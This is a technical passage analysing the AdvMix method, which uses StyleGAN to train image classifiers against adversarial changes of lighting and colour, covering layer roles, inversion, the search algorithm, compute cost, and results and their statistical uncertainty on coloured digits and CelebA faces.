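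Normally all eighteen layers receive the same w, but a user can give each layer its own code, making 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers in all. Style mixing takes the early layers' codes from one image and the late layers' codes from another. To prepare the generator for this, Karras and colleagues mixed two codes in 90% of the images it produced during training. They measured the effect with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Mixing two codes raised the distance from 4.42 to 8.22 without this training, but only from 4.40 to 5.11 with it. Mixed faces are therefore almost as realistic on average as ordinary generated ones, although the distance does not measure whether a particular face keeps its expression.

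For faces, Karras and colleagues describe the following division of labour:

| Layers, counted from 0 | Resolution | Main effect on a face |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 4 and 8 | Pose, face shape, general hair style, glasses |
| 4–7 | 16 and 32 | Smaller facial features, hair style, eyes open or closed |
| 8–17 | 64 to 1,024 | Colour scheme and fine texture |

The resolutions explain much of this. Each position in the 4 × 4 grid corresponds to a block of 256 × 256 pixels in the final image, so the first styles can affect only the image's broad arrangement. By the time the grid has 64 × 64 positions, the layout of the face is already set. A style multiplies an entire feature map by the same number, so at this stage it can easily tint the skin or brighten the picture but can't easily turn the head.

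StyleGAN learns this division by scale without any labels for pose or colour. The division suits AdvMix only if an image's label depends on the coarse features and not on the fine ones.

### Where the nuisance code begins

The paper by Gowal and colleagues and the code published with it differ on which layers vary. The code sets a "mixing level" of 8, which assigns layers 0 to 7 to z∥ and layers 8 to 17 to z⊥, the nuisance part. Each resolution has two layers, so z⊥ begins at 64 × 64. According to the paper, however, the nuisance layers in the face experiments run from 128 × 128 to 1,024 × 1,024, which would require a mixing level of 10. That range contains exactly eight layers, so the 8 may originally have been a count of the nuisance layers, but this is only a guess.

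The discrepancy probably matters little. Pose, face shape and glasses stay fixed in both versions. Gowal and colleagues also shrink every generated face to 64 × 64 pixels, so each pixel the classifier receives covers a block of 16 × 16 original pixels. Skin pores and single hairs mostly average out, while skin tone, make-up and lighting remain visible. Starting at 64 × 64 would add some variation in details just large enough to remain visible after shrinking, and would enlarge the nuisance code from 4,096 numbers to 5,120. The calculations below follow the code.

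In either version, the perturbation set covers only part of natural variation. The classifier is never trained on the same face seen from another angle, for example.

### Turning a photograph into a code

AdvMix starts from labelled photographs, so it needs inversion, which means finding a code that reproduces a given photograph. One can train a second network, an encoder, to compute the code in a single pass, or start from some code and improve it by gradient descent. Gradient descent is slower but, according to *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019), more reliable on images unlike the training data. The paper also found that using a separate code for each layer reproduced photographs well, while sharing one w across all the layers did not.

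Gowal and colleagues adapted this second approach. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows for each photograph x:

1. Average the codes w of many random draws, and give this average code to all eighteen layers.
2. Generate an image x̂ from the current code. Compare its pixels with those of x, and compare the features that VGG-16, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, computes from the two images.
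3. Keep the codes of layers 0 to 7, replace the rest with a new random draw, and generate a second image, x_mix. Compare its VGG features with those of x.
4. Adjust the 9,216 numbers to reduce the total error, and return to step 2, for 2,000 rounds in all.

With Aᵢ for the VGG features at layer i, and with each squared distance divided by the number of values in it, the total error is

‖x̂ − x‖² + Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ(x̂) − Aᵢ(x)‖² + ⅕ Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ(x_mix) − Aᵢ(x)‖²

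The average code is a good starting point because it produces an average-looking face. In tests by Abdal and colleagues, starting there gave a lower final error on faces than starting from random numbers, and the resulting codes were closer to the average. Matching pixels alone smoothed away facial detail in these tests, which justifies using the VGG features.

Gowal and colleagues added the last term, the mixing loss. Several codes can produce the same image, but with some of them the image loses its structure when the codes for the late layers change. Abdal and colleagues found an extreme case when they inverted pictures of cars with a generator trained only on faces. The reconstructions looked reasonable, but blending two of them revealed the outlines of human faces. They suspect that the early layers had produced something like a face and the late layers had made it look like a car. When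 they replaced the codes for the last nine layers, faces kept their structure but other kinds of image did not.

An ordinary photograph of a face could have a milder version of this problem if the late layers produced part of the mouth. The mixing loss discourages such codes by penalising them, in every round, if the early layers no longer produce the right face when combined with someone else's colours. It leaves out the pixel comparison because the colours are supposed to differ. Gowal and colleagues show pictures of the result but do not compare it with inversion without the mixing loss, so how much the loss contributes is unknown.

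### What inversion loses

Even a good inversion is approximate. Abdal and colleagues describe their reconstructed faces as slightly smoothed, with small details missing. The photographs must also be aligned like the generator's training images. When the team moved a face 140 pixels to the right, about a seventh of the image width, the result was sometimes no longer a valid face. Rotated or resized faces remained recognisable but came out blurry.

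The lost detail matters less in AdvMix because the classifier receives a 64 × 64 image, in which much of that detail would have disappeared anyway, and because the search replaces the late layers' codes. The encoding only has to preserve the part of the face that the first eight layers produce.

Later work on image editing confirms that an accurate code is not always a useful one. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) call this the distortion–editability trade-off in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*. They trained an encoder to keep the eighteen codes similar to one another and close to codes that the mapping network could have produced. These constraints raised its pixel error on faces from 0.03 to 0.05, but in a survey of 87 people, 86% of the answers rated its edited faces as more realistic than those from the same encoder trained without the constraints. Standard automatic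 measures of image quality often disagreed with the respondents and with each other.

Tov and colleagues also observe that codes found by optimisation, as in Algorithm 1, tend to reproduce the image more accurately than codes from an encoder but edit less well, because the optimisation can end at an arbitrary point. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) similarly calls inversion with separate layer codes ill-posed, and adds a penalty for codes that are unlikely under the distribution of w. The mixing loss is narrower than these remedies because it tests the code only on the one edit that AdvMix performs, though that may be enough for this purpose.

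These methods still gave up some reconstruction accuracy for better editing. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) reports highly accurate reconstructions that can be edited as well as those made with a single shared w, so part of the loss in the 2019 experiments came from the inversion methods available then.

Abdal and colleagues repeated their tests with StyleGAN models for cars, cats and bedrooms, and the reconstructions were much worse than for faces. They attribute this to the training images, which varied more in position, scale and quality than the face images.

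### The typical set

The search has to stay within nuisance codes similar to those used in training, because the generator will produce an image from any list of numbers. Gowal and colleagues base this limit on the typical set, an idea from information theory. A distribution's typical set is roughly the set of samples whose negative log-probability is close to the average.

These are not always the most probable points. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of random images whose pixel values follow a normal distribution around mid-grey. The plain grey image has the highest probability density, but no draw will ever look like it, because thousands of pixel values would have to land near the average at once. In d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all draws lie in a thin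 shell about √d from the centre.

For StyleGAN's input, d is 512 and √d is about 22.6. Gowal and colleagues define the set of nuisance codes as

Z⊥ = { map(z)⊥ : √d − δd^¼ ≤ ‖z‖₂ ≤ √d + δd^¼ }

where map is the mapping network, the symbol ⊥ selects the late layers' codes, and δ is a small constant. If δ were 0.3, for example, the allowed lengths of z would run from 21.2 to 24.1, a range that contains about 95% of random draws.

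In practice, this condition might not exclude any codes. Karras and colleagues describe StyleGAN's input space as normalised, so every z has the same length when it enters the mapping network. Only the direction of z then affects the image, and Z⊥ contains every code the mapping network can produce. Some of these codes give poor images. Karras and colleagues found that moving codes toward the average improves image quality but reduces variety. The published search does not include this step.

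Searching exactly this set would require changing z and computing gradients through the mapping network as well. To save computation, Gowal and colleagues draw a few codes at random and search close to each one by changing w directly.

### The search for the worst variant

Algorithm 2 receives the stored code of a training photograph, its label and the current classifier. The published code for it does the following:

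1. Generate an image from the stored code, run the classifier on it, and record the loss.
2. Draw a random z, pass it through the mapping network, and use the result as the nuisance code for layers 8 to 17.
3. Generate an image from the photograph's early codes and this nuisance code, and compute the loss. If it is the highest so far, keep the image.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the nuisance code, and move each number by 0.005 in the direction that raises the loss. If a number has strayed more than 0.03 from its random starting value, return it to that limit.
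5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the code has moved seven times, and then check the final image too.
6. Start again from step 2 with a new random draw, for five starts in all.

The classifier then trains on the image with the highest loss, using the photograph's label.

Steps 3 to 5 closely resemble the pixel search of Mądry and colleagues, which takes the same number of steps and also uses the gradient's sign. The random draw gives all ten late layers the same 512 numbers, but the gradient then changes each layer's copy separately. The final code can therefore lie slightly outside the set that the mapping network produces, although the limit of 0.03 keeps it close.

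The paper's pseudocode differs from the published code in two ways. Its first candidate is the original photograph instead of the reconstruction, and it can stop as soon as it finds a misclassified variant. The pseudocode therefore trains the classifier on the original photograph whenever the search fails, while the published code never trains it on original photographs. With the published code, any difference between StyleGAN's faces and real ones, such as the smoothness of StyleGAN's faces, becomes an additional distribution shift at test time.

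### The computing cost

The published AdvMix search generates 1 + 5 × 8 = 41 images per training example and computes 35 gradients, five times as many as the pixel search of Mądry and colleagues, which computes seven and uses no generator. Each AdvMix gradient also takes more computation because it passes through the generator as well as the classifier. In the face experiments, the generator probably accounts for most of the computation, since it produces over a million pixels, while the classifier has only five layers and receives 4,096 pixels. The first eight layers of the generator do the same calculation for all 41 images, but reusing their result would save little computation because these layers have the lowest resolutions.

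Stopping at the first misclassified variant would reduce the computation needed for the search, especially early in training, when the classifier makes many mistakes. RandMix generates only one image per example. Gowal and colleagues used a longer search to test a trained classifier, with ten starts of 20 steps, or 211 images for each test photograph.

Inversion takes even more computation. Each of its 2,000 rounds generates two images, so each photograph requires 4,000 images before training begins. The search needs about a fifth as many, 41 × 20 = 820 images per photograph over the 20 passes of the face experiments. Abdal and colleagues inverted one photograph in just under seven minutes on a high-end graphics processor, with 5,000 rounds and one generated image per round. At that speed, Algorithm 1 would take about five and a half minutes per photograph, or about 15,000 hours on a single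 processor for the roughly 163,000 training photographs in CelebA. Many processors can share the work, and every later classifier trained on the same photographs can reuse the stored codes, but the amount of computation makes the method harder to apply to a new collection.

### How much the random starts contribute

Seven steps of 0.005 would move a number by at most 0.035, so the limit of 0.03 takes effect only on the seventh step. That limit is small for a StyleGAN code. The codes of the faces that Abdal and colleagues inverted were about 30.7 from the average code. Spread evenly over 9,216 numbers, that distance is 30.7 / √9,216, or 0.32 per number. The search can therefore change each number by less than a tenth of its typical deviation from the average. Large changes, such as from pale skin in daylight to dark skin under a lamp, have to come from the random starts.

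This makes AdvMix look much like training the classifier on the worst of five random variants. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-ten training for rotations worked this way, without gradients. Random sampling finds common weaknesses easily but often misses rare ones. If 10% of nuisance codes fool the classifier on a given face, five draws include at least one 41% of the time. If only 1% do, the figure is 5%.

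A short move can still raise the loss a lot, because the search changes all 5,120 numbers in harmful directions at once. Suppose the loss is equally sensitive to every number, rising with some and falling with others. In arbitrary units, moving each number by 0.03 in its harmful direction would raise the loss by 5,120 × 0.03, or about 154. Random changes of 0.32 would mostly cancel out, typically changing the loss by only 0.32 × √5,120, or about 23. These figures are only illustrative, because the numbers in a real code are not independent and the loss is not linear. But they show why the gradient steps might matter more than their length suggests, for the same reason that tiny pixel changes can fool a classifier.

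No published ablation separates the effect of the extra random draws from that of the gradient steps. Gowal and colleagues compare AdvMix with RandMix, which uses one random draw and no gradient, so any difference between them could come from either or both.

Their results contain some indirect evidence that the gradient steps help. In one experiment with red, green and blue digits, they trained the generator on a set in which 99.9% of the digits were red. If the generator reproduces this proportion, five random draws will include another colour only about 0.5% of the time. RandMix scored 54% in this case, and 83% when 1% of the generator's training digits had other colours. Best-of-five sampling should score between these two, but AdvMix reached 85%. The comparison is rough because each case used a separately trained generator.

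The longer search used in testing supports the same conclusion. For the hardest of four face attributes, the RandMix classifier was right on 76% of unmodified photographs but on only 0.4% under the search with ten starts. Random draws alone could cause this drop only if the classifier misclassified about 40% or more of random variants on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Since RandMix had trained the classifier on exactly this kind of variant, the gradient steps probably caused much of the drop.

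A direct test would be to train one classifier on the worst of five random variants, without the gradient steps, and another on the worst of as many random variants as can be tried with the same amount of computation as AdvMix. Computing a gradient takes roughly as much computation as two additional passes through the networks, so AdvMix's 41 images and 35 gradients are equivalent to about 110 random draws. That many draws would find a weakness affecting 1% of nuisance codes 67% of the time. If random sampling on this scale matched AdvMix, the method would no longer need gradients through the generator and could use image generators or rendering programs that do not provide them.

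## What the first experiments showed on coloured digits and faces

Gowal and colleagues tested AdvMix on digits whose colours they controlled and on photographs of celebrities. With the digits, they knew in advance that the classifier should ignore colour. The photographs are closer to the natural variation the method is meant to handle, but nobody knows exactly which nuisance factors mislead a classifier trained on them.

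### Digits in misleading colours

The first dataset, Color-MNIST, consists of MNIST's handwritten digits with added colour. In the training set, each digit has its own typical colour. The colour of each 7, for instance, comes from a normal distribution centred on the typical colour for 7s, with a standard deviation of σ. If σ is zero, all 7s have the same colour, and a classifier can tell the digit from its colour alone. In the test set the colours are random, so a classifier that relies on them fails.

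Gowal and colleagues trained a separate StyleGAN on the training set for each value of σ and used the code for its highest resolution, 32 × 32, as the nuisance code. They trained a five-layer convolutional network as the classifier for five passes over the data. AdvMix and RandMix outperformed ordinary training, mixup and norm-bounded adversarial training at every σ, though the gap narrowed as colour became a weaker clue. Norm-bounded training did better than ordinary training and mixup because small pixel changes include slight changes of colour.

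RandMix could do well here because the ten digits, and so the ten typical colours, are about equally common in the generator's training set. To make some colours rare, the team trained more generators on mostly 0s and 1s, or on mostly 0s, with σ set to zero. They then repeated the experiment with only three colours (red, green and blue) and a linear classifier.

| Classifier | Generator's training digits | RandMix | AdvMix |
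|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Unbiased | 99.11% | 99.19% |
| Convolutional | Mostly 0s and 1s | 98.87% | 99.07% |
| Convolutional | Mostly 0s | 97.63% | 98.79% |
| Linear | Unbiased | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| Linear | 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| Linear | 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

MNIST's test set has 10,000 digits, so the convolutional networks in the first row differ by only eight errors, which could easily be chance. With a generator trained on mostly 0s, RandMix made 237 errors and AdvMix 121. Gowal and colleagues explain the small gaps by noting that every typical colour contains some red, green and blue, so a network trained on a few colours also learns something about the others.

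The linear classifier with three pure colours has no such help. It has a separate weight for each red, green and blue pixel value. A pure green digit on a black background has red and blue values of zero, so its classification depends on the green weights. Training on red digits doesn't change those weights, so the classifier in effect has to learn the digits three times, once for each colour. If RandMix was still right on about 89% of red digits in the last row, and the test colours were equally common, it was right on only about 36% of the green and blue ones.

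### How often each method meets a rare colour

With the 99.9% red generator, a single draw should produce a green or blue digit once in 1,000 times, and the five starts of an AdvMix search should include one about once in 200 (1 − 0.999⁵). Five passes over MNIST's 60,000 training digits make 300,000 training images, which gives the following numbers:

| Generator's training digits | Green or blue images in RandMix | AdvMix searches with a green or blue start |
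|---|---|---|
| 99% red | 3,000 | 14,700 |
| 99.9% red | 300 | 1,500 |

RandMix's 300 images amount to about 15 green and 15 blue examples of each digit over all of training. AdvMix can train on up to five times as many. It will usually select green and blue variants while the classifier still misreads them, because they then have the highest loss.

The extra starts alone probably do not explain AdvMix's 85.00%, because RandMix was trained on twice as many rare colours with the 99% generator and still scored lower. The gradient steps may have moved some red digits toward green or blue. AdvMix may also have learned from the digits' original colours, since its search includes the unaltered image as a candidate, while RandMix always replaces the colour. Gowal and colleagues do not state which colours the linear classifier's own training digits had, so it is hard to say how much this contributed.

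With an unbiased generator, RandMix scored 3.5 points higher than AdvMix. Gowal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training can be unstable. This explanation is less convincing for a linear classifier than for a deep network, because a linear classifier's loss is a convex function of its weights, and so is the highest loss over any fixed set of variants. Training therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, although five passes may not have been enough to reach the best weights. A simpler explanation is that the test measures average accuracy over random colours. RandMix with an unbiased generator minimises the average loss over those colours, while AdvMix, because a linear classifier cannot fit everything, gives up some average accuracy to do better on each digit's worst colour.

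### Four attributes of celebrity faces

For the second experiment, the team used CelebA, whose labels mark each of forty attributes as present or absent. They trained separate classifiers for smiling and for three other attributes, which they numbered from easier to harder and left unnamed because of their sensitive connotations. Each classifier was again a five-layer network. They used a StyleGAN already trained on FFHQ, a different collection of face photographs.

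The comparison also included two popular ways of altering training images. Cutout covers random parts of an image, and CutMix replaces parts of one image with parts of another. These are the accuracies on unmodified test photographs:

| Method | Attribute 1 | Smiling (attribute 2) | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| mixup | 97.22% | 90.95% | 85.16% | 76.80% |
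| Cutout | 96.92% | 90.44% | 84.94% | 76.59% |
| CutMix | 97.18% | 90.88% | 85.67% | 78.50% |
| Norm-bounded, ε = 4/255 | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% |
| Norm-bounded, ε = 8/255 | 95.22% | 89.29% | 79.46% | 74.39% |
| RandMix | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
| AdvMix | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

Gowal and colleagues report that AdvMix cut the error rate of a smile detector by 21%. The detector misclassified 9.78% of the test photographs after ordinary training (an accuracy of 90.22%) and 7.71% after training with AdvMix, a difference of 2.07 points. The CelebA test set has 19,962 photographs, according to the catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, so the number of errors fell from about 1,952 to about 1,539.

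The same calculation gives a cut of 30% for attribute 1, 13% for attribute 3 and 6% for attribute 4. AdvMix has a smaller advantage over the best of the other methods. It leads mixup by 0.34 points on attribute 1, norm-bounded training by 1.18 points on smiling and CutMix by 0.97 points on attribute 4. On attribute 3, CutMix is ahead by 0.02 points, or about four photographs, which is effectively a tie.

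RandMix scored within a quarter of a point of ordinary training on two attributes, a point better on attribute 3, and 1.6 points worse on attribute 4. It used the same generator as AdvMix, so access to a generator trained on other faces can't by itself explain AdvMix's results. Gowal and colleagues credit AdvMix's search for difficult variants, which RandMix can find only by chance.

AdvMix may also have benefited from training on real photographs, since the test consists of real faces. If the experiments followed the paper's pseudocode, AdvMix trained on the real photograph whenever its search failed, which probably happened for most photographs late in training. RandMix trained only on generated faces.

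### Accuracy when the search chooses the variant

Gowal and colleagues also ran the AdvMix search on the test photographs, with more starts and steps than in training. A photograph counts as misclassified "under perturbation" if the search finds any variant that the classifier gets wrong.

| Method | Attribute 1 | Smiling (attribute 2) | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.35% | 18.60% | 3.31% | 0.23% |
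| mixup | 50.48% | 30.49% | 3.51% | 0.03% |
| Cutout | 61.58% | 17.55% | 2.91% | 0.14% |
| CutMix | 32.86% | 15.46% | 1.47% | 0.19% |
| Norm-bounded, ε = 4/255 | 48.91% | 60.93% | 52.92% | 9.74% |
| Norm-bounded, ε = 8/255 | 45.01% | 56.19% | 62.71% | 5.68% |
| RandMix | 39.41% | 23.51% | 3.19% | 0.42% |
| AdvMix | 84.29% | 74.55% | 69.55% | 47.95% |

AdvMix has the highest accuracy in every column, but the test favours it, because the variants come from the same generator and the same kind of search as those it trained on. The results therefore show that AdvMix learned to resist this search on new faces, but not how it would handle lighting or make-up that StyleGAN renders badly or never produces.

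Norm-bounded training did surprisingly well, given that it uses no generated faces. At ε = 4/255 it raised the smile detector's accuracy under perturbation from 18.60% to 60.93%, while RandMix, which trained on variants from the same generator, reached only 23.51%. This is another sign that many of the failures come from the search's small gradient steps, which may act like norm-bounded perturbations. If so, 18.60% is a poor estimate of how an ordinary smile detector would perform under new lighting. A further test on random variants alone would have separated the effect of the search from that of the lighting.

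A useful baseline is a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the more common answer. Perturbing the image does not change this classifier's accuracy, which is at least 50% for a yes-or-no attribute. AdvMix's 47.95% on attribute 4 is below this baseline, although every other method scored below 10%. About half of the faces in CelebA are smiling, so the baseline for that attribute is about 50%, and AdvMix scores well above it.

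Many CelebA attributes are much less balanced. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) found in *Facial Attributes* that always guessing the more common answer gives an average error of only 19.96% over all forty attributes. Because three attributes are unnamed, readers can't tell how much of the 97.56% on attribute 1, for example, comes from recognising the attribute rather than guessing the more common answer.

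In five examples from Gowal and colleagues, the search started from generated faces that an ordinary smile detector classified as "not smiling", and it changed the classification of four. Brighter skin and rosier cheeks tended to shift the classification to "smiling". Gowal and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned to associate signs of flash photography with smiling, since people often smile for flash photos. If so, this is a spurious correlation of the kind AdvMix should remove, but five faces are too few to establish this explanation.

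### How much could be chance

The published tables give one accuracy per method and attribute, without repeated runs or error bars. These scores could differ by chance with another set of test photographs or another run of the same training.

The first can be estimated from the size of the test set. For an accuracy p on n independent photographs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the smiling attribute, this is about 0.21 points with ordinary training and 0.19 with AdvMix. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.28 points, and the gain of 2.07 points is about seven times that. The gains on the other three attributes are three to seven times their standard errors.

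However, the photographs are not fully independent. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), which introduced CelebA, describes a test set of only a thousand people with about twenty pictures each. If errors on pictures of the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors would be √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or 1.7, times as large. AdvMix's gain on smiling would still be more than four standard errors, but its gain on attribute 4 would be only about two. Its lead over the best rival on attributes 1 and 4 could easily be due to chance. But all the methods were tested on the same photographs and probably fail on many of the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise than this calculation assumes.

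*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives a simple formula for the second kind of chance. For converged training on a two-class task, the variance between runs is approximately the error rate divided by 2n. For the smile detectors, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.16 points for ordinary training, 0.14 for AdvMix and 0.21 for the difference between them. By this estimate, chance differences between runs can't explain the gain.

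The formula fails for short training. Networks that Jordan trained for four passes over CIFAR-10 varied by 0.56 points, while an estimate that treats errors as independent predicted 0.22. The formula fitted well after 64 passes, or 3.2 million training images, and the CelebA networks saw a similar number, about 3.3 million, in their 20 passes. But Jordan used ordinary training, and Gowal and colleagues call adversarial training potentially unstable. If each run varied by half a point, two single runs would typically differ by 0.7 points. The gain on smiling would still be three times that difference, but the gains on attributes 1 and 4 would be much less certain.

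Error bars also do not cover the uncertainty that comes from the choice of settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) ran a related test with coloured digits several times for each method. In the environment where colour was most misleading, ordinary training scored 10% with settings chosen on the training environments and 30% with settings chosen on the test environment. Such differences can be larger than those between methods, so a fair comparison has to tune every method the same way.

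### A weak smile detector and a familiar test set

The smile detectors were not strong for 2019. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* had reported 92% accuracy for its own system and 89% for an older one that used hand-designed features instead of a deep network. *Registration-free Face-SSD* (2019) reached 92.81%. Gowal and colleagues' ordinary detector, at 90.22%, was only slightly better than the older system, and AdvMix raised it to about the level others had reached without a generator. The other systems used different networks and larger images, so the figures do not rank the training methods. But they leave open whether AdvMix would improve a detector that already makes fewer errors.

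The labels are also imperfect. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces, and in 196 of them only one copy was labelled "smiling". This suggests that about 2% of the smile labels are wrong, or about 400 in the test set, which is close to the number of errors AdvMix removed. When two people labelled 1,000 of the faces again, they disagreed about whether 141 of them were smiling. Such noise should affect all methods about equally, unless it depends on something like lighting, which AdvMix trains a classifier to ignore.

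A more serious limit is that the face experiment mainly tests ordinary generalisation, although the paper's title includes the word "wild". The test photographs show people who are not in the training set, but they come from the same collection and are similar in style. Gowal and colleagues argue that AdvMix's higher accuracy seems to indicate a slight shift between the two sets, at least in the finer image style, but they do not measure such a shift separately. AdvMix could also have helped by making the training data more varied, as mixup and CutMix presumably did on several attributes.

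Photographs from another source would have made a harder test, and some were available. *Registration-free Face-SSD* trained a smile detector on CelebA and tested it on GENKI-4K, a separate set of 4,000 images with different characteristics. The CelebA paper collected 3,876 mobile-phone photographs to check whether its face detector would work on images from another source.

### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

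For the perturbations that Gowal and colleagues tested, the results support their view that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. On all four attributes, AdvMix was the most robust method and was more accurate than ordinary training on unmodified photographs. The gain on smiling is the strongest evidence.

In Gowal and colleagues' results, norm-bounded training at ε = 4/255 raised the smile detector's accuracy to 91.11%, almost a point more than with ordinary training, but lowered accuracy on the other three attributes by between one and two points. The smile result is an exception to their claim that norm-bounded training consistently trades accuracy for robustness. Tsipras and colleagues had already found that norm-bounded training can improve accuracy when training data are scarce, but scarcity is an unlikely explanation here because CelebA has more than 160,000 training photographs.

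The proof by Tsipras and colleagues covers only norm-bounded changes, and even for those the conflict may depend on the classifier. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. They prove that if the most accurate classifier has a smooth boundary, the most robust classifier's boundary lies within a constant times ε of it. If the most accurate classifier's boundary has corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε. A small ε therefore moves the boundary only a little.

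This result limits the distance between the boundaries, not the error rate, and it requires smoothly distributed data, unlike the data in the example by Tsipras and colleagues. For finite data, the guarantee needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of input values and C is between 1.5 and 3. With ε at 0.1 and a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, that is more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ examples, far more than any real training set contains.

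Robustness to the AdvMix search and accuracy on ordinary photographs also seem largely separate. On attribute 3, CutMix and AdvMix are equally accurate on unmodified photographs, but under perturbation CutMix scores 1.47% and AdvMix 69.55%.

If flash lighting predicted smiles throughout CelebA, a classifier that ignored it should lose some accuracy on the test set, but AdvMix gained accuracy. The correlations it removed may have been chance patterns in the training photographs that did not hold in the test set, or the benefit of more varied training data may have outweighed the loss.

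Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) reported similar gains a year earlier in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, with results averaged over five networks. They trained a separate generator for each class and searched its latent code for images that the classifier got wrong. They argue that because such images could occur in the real data, robustness to them is essentially the same as generalisation. The training clearly improved accuracy on synthetic letters and handwritten characters, but it helped less on clothing images and on CelebA, where their generators produced mostly unrealistic faces. They expected better generators to increase the benefit. AdvMix's gains on CelebA with the much more realistic StyleGAN are consistent with this, although the two teams used different attributes and networks.

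## When changing the nuisance code changes the label

AdvMix gives every generated variant the label of the original photograph. This is correct only if the fixed part of the code, z∥, contains everything that determines the label. Such a code is rarely available. One reason, according to Gowal and colleagues, is that people do not always know which changes should affect the label.

### The split depends on the task

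Gowal and colleagues say a smile detector should be robust to changes such as a different skin tone. But a program that diagnoses skin conditions relies partly on colour. AdvMix would train it on images of evenly coloured skin labelled as a rash, so it would learn to ignore redness.

AdvMix would likewise train a hair-colour classifier on dark-haired faces labelled "blond". The three face attributes in the 2019 experiments are unnamed, so readers cannot check whether the split suits them. Gowal and colleagues also mention that someone might use AdvMix to make a classifier more biased, though they expect other methods to be more effective.

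### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Even when the task is clear, the generator's code has to separate the relevant factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled images alone cannot guarantee this. Any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density has infinitely many alternative codes with the same distribution, in which every number depends on every factor. A generator that uses one of these codes can produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no algorithm given only the images can identify the disentangled code.

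The proof constructs such a code in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the resulting point so that every coordinate mixes all the factors. Independent standard normal values form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.
4. Reverse steps 2 and 1 to return to the original scales.

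Suppose a face is at the 84th percentile for smiling and the 50th for brightness. Step 2 gives the values 1 and 0, and a rotation of 45 degrees turns them into 0.71 and 0.71. If we replace the second number, the supposed nuisance code, with 0 and rotate back, we get 0.5 and −0.5. This change weakens the smile to the 69th percentile and lowers the brightness to the 31st.

Locatello and colleagues point out that unsupervised disentanglement may still be possible with built-in assumptions that suit the data. StyleGAN's division of its layers by scale is one such assumption.

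The team trained more than 12,000 models to test whether existing methods had suitable assumptions. They ran six methods, each with six settings and 50 random starts, on seven collections of simple images whose factors they knew. All six were variational autoencoders, which train an encoder and a decoder together and keep the codes close to a simple distribution. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start.

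The team also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Reconstruction error, for instance, was a poor guide. Settings that scored best on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another in only 59.3% of trials. The models were small and the scenes simple, so we can infer little about StyleGAN from these percentages, but the proof applies to any generator whose factors are independent.

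### Information that restores identifiability

Statisticians call factors identifiable if the data and assumptions determine them, apart from harmless differences such as their order or scale. Pairs of related images can make factors identifiable. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) consider pairs that differ in only a few factors, such as two video frames in which a robot's arm has moved but the background hasn't changed. They prove that a model that reproduces the distribution of these pairs must separate all the factors, even if nobody knows which ones changed in each pair. The theorem assumes independent factors, unlimited data, a known number of changes per pair, and enough variety in which factors the pairs share.

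The practical method encodes both images and averages the numbers that differ least between the two codes, so that both codes share the same values there. It estimates how many factors changed, and it worked reliably in a study of more than 15,000 models on five image collections, including one of a real robot. The earlier *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) describes training with more information, on pairs for which the changed attribute is known, but still reports no general guarantee that a model will separate all the factors.

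A few labels can also be enough. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models and found that 100 labelled images were enough to select well-disentangled ones. Using the labels in training worked even better. Rounding the labels to five values or giving each a 10% chance of being random did little harm. But the labels have to describe the factors themselves. CelebA's smile labels, for example, don't show which photographs were taken with a flash.

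AdvMix only needs to separate the factors into two blocks, one with everything relevant to the label and one with the rest. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that known image changes can identify the first block. A network receives two versions of each image that share their "content" but may differ in any part of their "style". It learns to give both versions the same code while spreading the codes of different images as widely as possible. In the ideal case, the code contains all of the content and nothing about the style beyond what the content implies. This holds even if style depends on content, as when the lighting in a photograph depends on the object.

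The experiments show that suitable changes are hard to choose. The team rendered seven kinds of 3D object, trained a network on altered pairs, and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the kind of object from the network's code. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Difference between the two versions | Accuracy on the kind of object |
|---|---|
| Small crops | 14% |
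| Large crops | 28% |
| Colour distortion | 42% |
| Rotation and colour distortion | 59% |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 97% |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% |
| Colours changed in the renderer | 100% |

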